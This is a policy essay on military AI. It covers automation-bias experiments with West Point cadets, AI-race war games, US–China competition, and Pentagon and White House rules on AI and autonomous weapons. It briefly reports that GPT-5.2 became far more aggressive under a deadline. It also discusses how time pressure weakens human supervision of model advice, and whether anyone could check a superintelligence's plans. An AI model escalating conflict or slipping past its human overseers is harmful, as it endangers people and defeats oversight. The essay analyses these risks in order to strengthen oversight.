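Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) addressed this problem in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians.

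Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In the trials where it was wrong, its recommendations changed an estimated 8.3 percent of cadets' answers and 18.2 percent of civilians' answers, after adjustment. The only thing at stake in the survey was a tiny course bonus.

Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also volunteered, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. By then, far more people had used AI and seen it make mistakes. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it appears to include people who kept their first answer because it already agreed with the AI.

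Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues still see the difference as well-calibrated trust, which it usually would be outside an experiment. Officers who learn to trust tested systems depend on others having tested them properly, and a government in a hurry is likely to cut testing.

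Advice from a language model may be harder to resist, because a fluent argument is harder to check than a visible detail such as the shape of a wing. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, published in Defense One, reports research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The size of the effect in a command post is unknown, because the participants were not soldiers in a crisis.

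### Why approval may involve little checking

Someone who formally makes every decision may still supervise very few of them. For example, an officer who has to approve or reject 80 recommended targets in an eight-hour shift has six minutes for each. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, the officer can check 16 and must decide on the other 64 without one. If 95 percent of the machine's recommendations are right, accepting all 64 would mean about three mistaken strikes per shift, though the records would show that a human approved every target.

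A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones can be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong has little reason to spend half an hour on the next one, particularly if more are waiting.

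The pressure can also come from above. A former senior military official told Defense One that commanders demand more targets as a war goes on, because after about two weeks they have worked through much of their original list. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected its users' judgement. Kahn and colleagues write that standing procedures might require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual officers to be sceptical would do little to prevent this, because they would be following orders.

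Neither aircraft experiment isolates the effect of time pressure. People in the nine-country survey were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, in addition to allowing less time. An experiment that varied only the time limit would be easy to run and much more informative.

### People playing governments in an AI race

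Senior officials decide how much time their staff get and whether to hurry an AI programme. Researchers can study such decisions by asking people to play the officials. Intelligence Rising, a strategy game that researchers first developed in 2018, lets participants explore how AI might develop and how governments and companies might respond. Its designers also use it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which makes the results less convincing as evidence. Players who have just learned that a race could be catastrophic may cooperate more than real ministers would.

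*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on structured interviews with three senior facilitators of the game. Facilitators who have watched many groups play can spot patterns that a single group would miss. But they may remember the dramatic games best, so their recollections are a poor basis for estimating how often players cut back on safety or cooperated.

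Each of RAND's Day After AGI exercises opens with a scenario that combines an acute threat to American security with a step towards much more powerful AI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Participants discuss what the scenario means for the United States, with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times, as they report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. The players formed a mock committee of the president's top security officials and recommended a response.

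These exercises can show how American officials might argue with one another, but they are much less useful for estimating whether the United States and China would cooperate. The scenario determines what China does, rather than a rival team with its own fears and interests. The exercises also open with an emergency, so players lose the important option of slowing down years earlier. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, describes its goal as preparedness rather than prediction. The recommendations reflect that goal. For instance, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better monitoring of AI proliferation and earlier warning of biological threats.

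A small number of runs makes it hard to estimate how often players cut safety. If groups cut safety half the time, there would still be a 6 percent chance that all four groups in a four-run exercise did so, and the same chance that none did. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, but pooling results from different scenarios would reveal little unless the designers had kept most conditions the same.

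League and Dawson point out that war games usually have small, poorly controlled samples, largely because human players are expensive. Games also strongly bias players towards action, whereas real governments often wait. League and Dawson want designers to run the same game many times and change one condition at a time. In a game about an AI race, designers might give some groups an hour to approve a deployment and others a week, then compare how many asked for more testing. AI players would make repeated runs affordable, but the results would then depend on how closely the models behaved like ministers.

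### How speed could weaken supervision

Time pressure could worsen a model's advice and weaken human checking at the same time. As an invented example, suppose a model gives dangerous advice 5 percent of the time and officers catch 80 percent of it, so dangerous advice gets through 1 percent of the time. If a deadline doubles the rate of dangerous advice to 10 percent and officers catch only half of it, dangerous advice gets through 5 percent of the time. None of these experiments had a hurried officer supervise a model that was also working to a deadline, although this is how armed forces would use such systems in a crisis.

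The evidence makes it plausible that time pressure increases escalation and weakens human supervision, but it does not establish the size of the effect. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive with a deadline, whereas Claude barely changed. People relied on advice slightly more in rounds that were both shorter and harder. The government exercises have not yet shown whether having less time makes officials accept less review. Inexpensive measures can reduce the danger, including instructions to consider de-escalation, better training and honest information about how well a system works. They all require someone with enough authority to insist on them when others want to move faster.

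Giving people more time might not be enough for them to supervise a superintelligence. Kahn and colleagues left the hardest aircraft rounds out of their measure of automation bias because one identifying feature was completely hidden, so nobody could tell by looking whether the advice was right. A person who had to approve a superintelligence's plans might never be able to tell by looking whether a plan was right.

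## Are governments racing to build superintelligence?

"The AI race" can refer to ordinary economic competition, to armed forces rushing to deploy AI, or to governments trying to build superintelligence before their rivals do. People easily confuse these meanings because the same speeches, chips and data centres serve as evidence for all three. A government might subsidise a data centre because it wants better weather forecasts, better drones or superintelligence. Showing that states are racing to build superintelligence would require evidence that they want it and that they are hurrying because they expect a rival to get there first.

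### Economic and military competition

States compete in AI. In January 2025, an order from President Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). China has aimed since 2017 to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Neither goal requires superintelligence, because a country could reach either with better chips, more robots and wider use of existing kinds of model.

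The political leaders of the American armed forces are also in a hurry to adopt AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX in January 2026 that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). A Pentagon official told the AP that the aim was to find and strike targets faster. But Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands American special operations forces, warned that troops must be very careful about using AI in lethal operations, and his senior enlisted adviser mostly wanted to use it for paperwork. Helen Toner of Georgetown University thinks the military is more cautious about new technology than the public realizes, because commanders don't want to hit their own side or the wrong target.

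China's armed forces have their own programme for what they call "intelligentised" warfare, and each side studies the other. This fits the definition of a race fairly well, although both would probably want faster targeting software even without a close rival.

### American plans

The clearest official call for a race to something like superintelligence came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024 was a government programme to acquire AGI, the technology news site MeriTalk reported. The commission wanted AI companies to get long-term contracts and the Pentagon to give the project top priority. It described AGI as matching or exceeding people in every cognitive domain and surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which comes close to superintelligence. The commission advises Congress and has no power to start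 such a programme itself.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, but most of it is industrial policy on data centres, electricity, exports of American AI and adoption by government. It also recommends research on making AI easier to understand and control. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasises the plan's call to remove "onerous regulations" that hinder American leadership.

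In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Department of Energy to set up a shared computing platform using its national laboratories' supercomputers. Scientists are to use the platform to train models on government data and automate experiments in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials. The mission's stated purpose is to speed up science, though automated research could one day help somebody build superintelligence.

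Federal spending on AI doesn't appear to be on the scale of the Manhattan Project either. At its peak, that project used about 0.4 percent of American economic output in a year, a share that would now be roughly $120 billion. In 2025, the government spent $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research, less than 3 percent of that amount. Secret military spending could add to the total, but the investment on this scale has come from the private sector, which invested more than $109 billion in 2024.

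The government has also weakened its own AI expertise. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting body, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, including most of the government's AI staff. The government would hardly have targeted these staff if it were determined to build superintelligence itself.

The US government is therefore better described as helping private companies that want to build superintelligence than as building it itself. This still matters for normative control, because Congress would have to fund a government programme and could hold hearings on how the money was spent, but it has much less power over a company that raises its own capital.

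Official language has become less useful as evidence of a race to build superintelligence since 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). A federal "Super Intelligence" budget may now pay for ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms.

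### The order Trump did not sign

On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to watch. The draft would have set up voluntary government reviews of powerful models before release. Officials were worried about what hackers could do with such models, and Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) names Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos as one source of the concern.

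Trump called off the signing ceremony for his AI executive order a few hours before it was to start. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Some of Nextgov's sources said the reason was that several chief executives could not attend. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the order by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted".

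These accounts are compatible, and they leave it unclear how much fear of China influenced the decision. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build AI, so they had their own reasons to oppose government reviews. But Trump publicly cited China as his reason for stopping a measure that would not have required companies to do anything.

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a leaked draft. The most important change, which Lennett points out, is that developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive a model, down from 90 in the draft.

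The full text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the system. It works as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
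3. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and help choose the companies or utilities that receive it next.

The order also set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

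*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected by contrast that such "voluntary" schemes give officials many informal ways to pressure companies.

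Cameron is right about the direction, since the government will see some dangerous models earlier. But the order does little for normative control. The tests are secret and concern only hacking, so the public will learn nothing from them about surveillance, weapons or the risk of losing control. The NSA also does hacking itself, so it has an interest in the models it is judging. The episode is modest evidence that rivalry erodes safeguards, because the China argument accompanied only a twelve-day delay and a shorter review that was optional anyway.

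In September the administration turned to self-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House after a series of alarming safety failures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means no court can enforce it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but described it as only a start. Three days after the signing, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down cooperation with China on safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

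### Is China racing?

China's recent plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 its State Council published the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A government can meet these targets with cheap models that are good enough for factories, hospitals and phones. A month earlier, China had published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation.

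Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China doesn't talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who wrote in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

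Some leading Chinese companies do aim to build AGI or superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. DeepSeek's founder has also said that his company aims to build AGI. American executives say much the same. These are the companies' goals, but the Chinese Communist Party has a great deal of power over private firms, so it could adopt them quickly if it chose to.

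A shortage of chips also makes China's intentions hard to read. A government that wanted superintelligence but lacked the computing power to build it might well focus on adoption in the meantime, and from outside it would look like a government that wasn't interested. China's open release of its best models is better evidence against a state race, because a country that expected superintelligence to bring dominance would have reason to keep its most advanced work secret. If Beijing stopped these releases, moved top researchers into a secret project and reserved the best chips for it, Rendall and colleagues' conclusion would need to change.

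### Chips and export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It has since loosened some rules, such as those on Nvidia's H200, and tightened others. Chinese companies had been getting around the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

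China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft that covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose was to prevent misuse.

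Each government can describe its controls as defensive. American officials say they want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons, but a Chinese official who sees a commercial company like Moonshot lose its computing power may reasonably conclude that the aim is to hold back the whole economy. An American official may see the Chinese draft rules as the first step towards hiding important advances. The draft weakens the argument that the competition lacks the secrecy and controls of an arms race, although the exemptions are wide and the rules are not final.

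Export controls on chips don't prove that either government is racing to build superintelligence, because the same chips run shopping recommendations, military software and the most advanced research. Their effect on a race is also uncertain, because they may well increase both the American lead and hostility between the two governments, and these have opposite effects in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

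### Using the race to weaken rules at home

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether deregulation would help them win. He calls the belief that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules slow companies down a lot, and that a country will be more secure if it races without these rules.

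American politicians have often argued this way. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban didn't become law. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens with the claim that American leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains". The order also gives reasons unrelated to China, including that fifty sets of rules would burden start-ups and that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

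Companies have supplied some of the same language. When the administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) examines technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to past cases in which groups with special access to information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats, though they allow that some of the people who tell the story of a race believe it.

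Abiri's case against the first assumption is strong, given how quickly rivals have closed the gap. He is less convincing on the second. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and claims that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". But much of the research he relies on concerns pollution rules. One review he cites found that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technologies. These findings may not apply to AI. A car maker has years to prepare for an emissions standard, whereas three months of compulsory testing would do much more harm to an AI company whose lead over the next company was also three months.

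On security, he warns that deregulation would first make cyber attacks and disinformation easier, then help small groups make biological weapons, and finally leave governments deploying AI that nobody can control. A rule against releasing a model that can help make a pathogen clearly protects the country that adopts it, but not every AI rule does. Repealing Colorado's discrimination law, for instance, might be unfair to job applicants without making anyone less safe from China.

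### The cost of falling behind

Competition over AI has real consequences, though critics of the race story can make it sound imaginary. If a country fell far behind, its companies would lose customers and talented staff, and its armed forces might face drones or hacking tools they couldn't stop. Amodei wants AI development to slow down but still takes the Chinese threat seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He expects that if they slowed further, those projects would take risks American companies avoid and might go on to dominate democracies militarily. By Raschka's measure of public models, his rule would allow a total delay of about three months.

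Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead consists of. The United States might have the best model while China has AI in more factories and vehicles. A lead in hacking would be dangerous if the other side couldn't detect the attacks or recover from them, but a slightly higher score on a general test might change nothing. China would need minerals, factories and trained soldiers to turn a better model into a better army. These are the right questions, because a government can't judge how much safety to give up to keep a capability unless it can say which one it fears losing.

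He also accuses Amodei of assuming that Chinese AI would stay obedient while American AI might not. This is a little unfair, since Amodei mentions the danger that China would lose control first. The more important objection is that a large American lead might provoke China to act first, against Taiwan or the American AI industry.

### What experts and the public want

The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35 percent wanted slower progress, 38 percent wanted faster progress and 27 percent preferred the current speed. Researchers were therefore divided about speed even when losing to China was not a concern. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 percent of the researchers also saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge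 by 2043.

Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Survey respondents who were asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median answer of 5 percent. Another group was asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 percent, even though this is only one way for the first outcome to happen and so can't be more likely. Estimates like these show that many researchers are worried, but they are too unstable to determine how much risk a government should accept.

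Most Americans want their country to lead in AI and also want safety rules. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that favours a strong American lead in AI, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. When asked to choose, 80 percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development, and 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. The question about rules didn't mention China, and some people might have answered differently if asked whether they would keep the rules while China moved ahead.

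In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. This suggests that Beijing faces less public resistance to spreading AI through the economy. It is weak evidence of support for superintelligence, because somebody who likes a translation app may still not want a machine that nobody can switch off. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole.

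## What military rules on AI now say

The Americans who told Gallup they would rather keep safety rules than develop AI faster have little influence over the rules for military AI. Congress legislates on a few points and the president gives general orders, but the Pentagon writes most of the detailed rules and can change them without a vote. The administration has changed many of them since January 2026.

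### The Pentagon's January strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out his AI strategy on 9 January in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" because, he wrote, military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". The memorandum is unusually direct evidence that rivalry weakens safeguards, because Hegseth cites the race and then lists the procedures he wants removed, though he may have wanted to cut them anyway.

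In its best-known sentence, Hegseth tells his staff to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean making an AI system pursue the aims its designers intend, and in that sense he is telling the armed forces to use AI that may not do what they want. But officials also use it to mean agreement between offices. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes a speech in which Hegseth said almost the same thing right after complaining about committees that take months or years, which fits the second meaning better.

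His practical orders are much clearer:

- Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon is to treat this as a primary criterion when it chooses what to buy.
- The Pentagon's AI office must report every month on how quickly seven leading projects deploy AI. One of these projects is developing AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
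- Officials must eliminate "blockers". The list includes slow hiring and contracting, but also testing and certification.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
- By 8 July 2026, 180 days after the memorandum, every contract for AI services was to include an "any lawful use" clause. Such a clause lets the government use a supplier's AI for everything the law permits, whatever the supplier's own usage policy says.

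The Pentagon will measure speed, how much people use the AI and its effect on missions, but Hegseth did not ask for a measure of how often the AI is wrong. A serious error might show up as a poor effect on a mission, but only after it had happened. A team that needs six weeks to test a new model on its own data would miss the 30-day target, and its managers would have to justify a visible delay by pointing to mistakes that the testing might prevent.

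Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also called for rapid adoption of commercial models, but the new strategy does not mention ethical use. It doesn't explicitly cancel older policies on human control, but Hegseth told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his orders.

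Congress has moved much more slowly. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the annual defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. By then, suppliers will have released many new models under the 30-day rule. The act also counts a system as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, which could exclude a very powerful model restricted to a small team of planners.

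### NSPM-11

In June, Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order all the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but he also required the AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. For example, an army's software for finding tanks in drone footage is reliable if it works under the expected conditions and robust if it still works in smoke or snow. It is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives, and controllable if they can monitor what it does and correct it.

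These are good requirements, and steerability is close to what researchers call alignment. But all four concern technical control, so software for spying on political opponents could meet them all.

Under the heading of accountability, NSPM-11 bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The surveillance rule bans only what is already unlawful or unauthorised. If the law lets an agency buy people's location records from a data broker, for example, the agency can use AI to work out whom they met.

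The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. On a strict reading, suppliers may never have the ability to disable such a system, even with permission. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes a milder rule that lets suppliers disable a system with prior approval.

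This rule is meant to keep a pilot from losing her targeting software mid-mission because a company has changed its mind about the war. But a supplier may also be the first to notice a dangerous fault. If a company found that its latest update made the software misclassify ambulances as troop carriers, it would need the government's approval to fix it.

As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress. Commentators widely see these rules as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

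### What Trump replaced

NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, which is reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). Biden also wanted the security agencies to use more AI, and warned that the United States would otherwise risk losing ground to its competitors. But he gave a civilian body, the AI Safety Institute, the main role in voluntary testing of the most advanced models. Its tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and the models' ability to act on their own.

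The detailed rules were in a separate framework. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, says the framework banned some uses of AI, identified "high-impact" uses needing extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. One ban stopped agencies from removing humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The nuclear principle survives in the defence act for fiscal 2025, in which Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

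EPIC mainly objects that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights without telling them how. It also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of American "citizens", although many noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

Two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, are more positive in their separate assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden and co-wrote the aircraft experiments on automation bias, finds more continuity than change. Experts from both parties have long wanted named humans to be responsible for what military AI does, and NSPM-11 requires this. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to follow its own rules.

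Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. The government depends on AI it didn't build, so it demands testing, monitoring and the ability to cut off a system that goes wrong. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main safeguards into law, because NSPM-11 leaves open who decides what counts as lawful use.

Horowitz is right about the principles, and EPIC is right that the memorandum doesn't specify which uses need extra review. But EPIC leaves out that Trump ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, to follow the civilian rules as far as appropriate. Those rules require testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI. If the new policy includes similar requirements, agencies will have lost less than EPIC fears. However, some of the new rules will be in a classified annex, so the public may never be able to make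 a full comparison.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. American policy allows such weapons, but the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires their designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

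Even senior officers have misunderstood this standard. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who said in 2021 that a human had to be in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement, and says he was "simply wrong". Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive requires people to be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. For example, a commander might establish that the only radars operating in a valley belong to the enemy, then launch a drone that searches the valley for three hours and destroys every radar it finds. The commander would have exercised judgement even though nobody approved each strike.

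The directive's review process is more demanding than this standard. An autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development begins. It needs a second approval before troops can use it, from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and from the vice chairman. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews for an "urgent military need".

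The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out a gap in this rule, which doesn't require another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may be another way around the reviews. The directive isn't a statute, so the board's power to waive "non-statutory requirements" seems to cover it. The under secretary for research and engineering, who set up the board, is also one of the officials who must approve a weapon before development. It isn't clear whether the board has used its power this way.

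The directive also doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, mines or systems that aren't weapons, according to the excerpts in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It therefore wouldn't cover an AI agent that shut off a city's electricity by hacking, even though hacking is one of the things current models do best. It also wouldn't cover decision-support software that recommends targets to a human who formally decides, as long as the software wasn't part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

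Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical dangers of autonomous weapons. The human-judgement standard is vague, but requiring several senior officials to approve a project twice is a real obstacle to careless ones. These reviews matter more than the wording of the standard, and they are what a government in a hurry would be most tempted to shorten.

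### Has the revised directive appeared?

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the deadline was 3 September 2026. No revised text appeared to be public in early December, and there was no public account of any changes. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the new version without publishing it. Congress should know which happened, because the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2023 version is the latest available to the public.

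Senator Ruben Gallego had expected the revision to come too quickly. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. Horowitz thought that an update made sense because AI had changed so much since 2023, and that a clearer text could help the public understand the policy.

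NSPM-11 also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. Annual reviews could help the directive keep up with the technology, but they also make it less dependable for anyone outside the Pentagon. A company that agreed to "any lawful use" because it trusted the human-judgement standard could find that the standard had changed a year later.

Congress could prevent this by putting the standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 requires appropriate human judgement and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The House draft gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and requires procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending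 an attack. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft doesn't directly address the existing waiver process. If the final law left the waiver in place, the Pentagon could still skip the reviews in an emergency.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets the command's timetable. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should have its first operational capability by 1 October.

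A new command of this kind requires legislation. The planners intend to consult Congress by the end of December on the powers they want, including the power to buy equipment. But according to their memorandum, if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defence secretary can delegate the authority he already has. The Pentagon could therefore begin much of the work before Congress agrees to it.

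The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and to make war more expensive for the enemy than for the United States. A single commander could make accountability easier, since the services now run separate programmes and can blame one another when something goes wrong. But a commander whom the Pentagon judges by the number of drones delivered would also have a strong interest in quick reviews. It would be safest to leave approval of new weapons with officials outside the command.

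### Chinese doctrine and China's position on human control

China has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so a comparison has to rely on strategy papers, articles by officers and statements by diplomats. China's 2019 defence white paper described modern war as "informationised" and said intelligent warfare was approaching. Informationised warfare uses networks to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Intelligent warfare adds AI that does much of the analysis and makes some of the decisions, so that a force can find its enemy's weak points and attack before the enemy understands what is happening.

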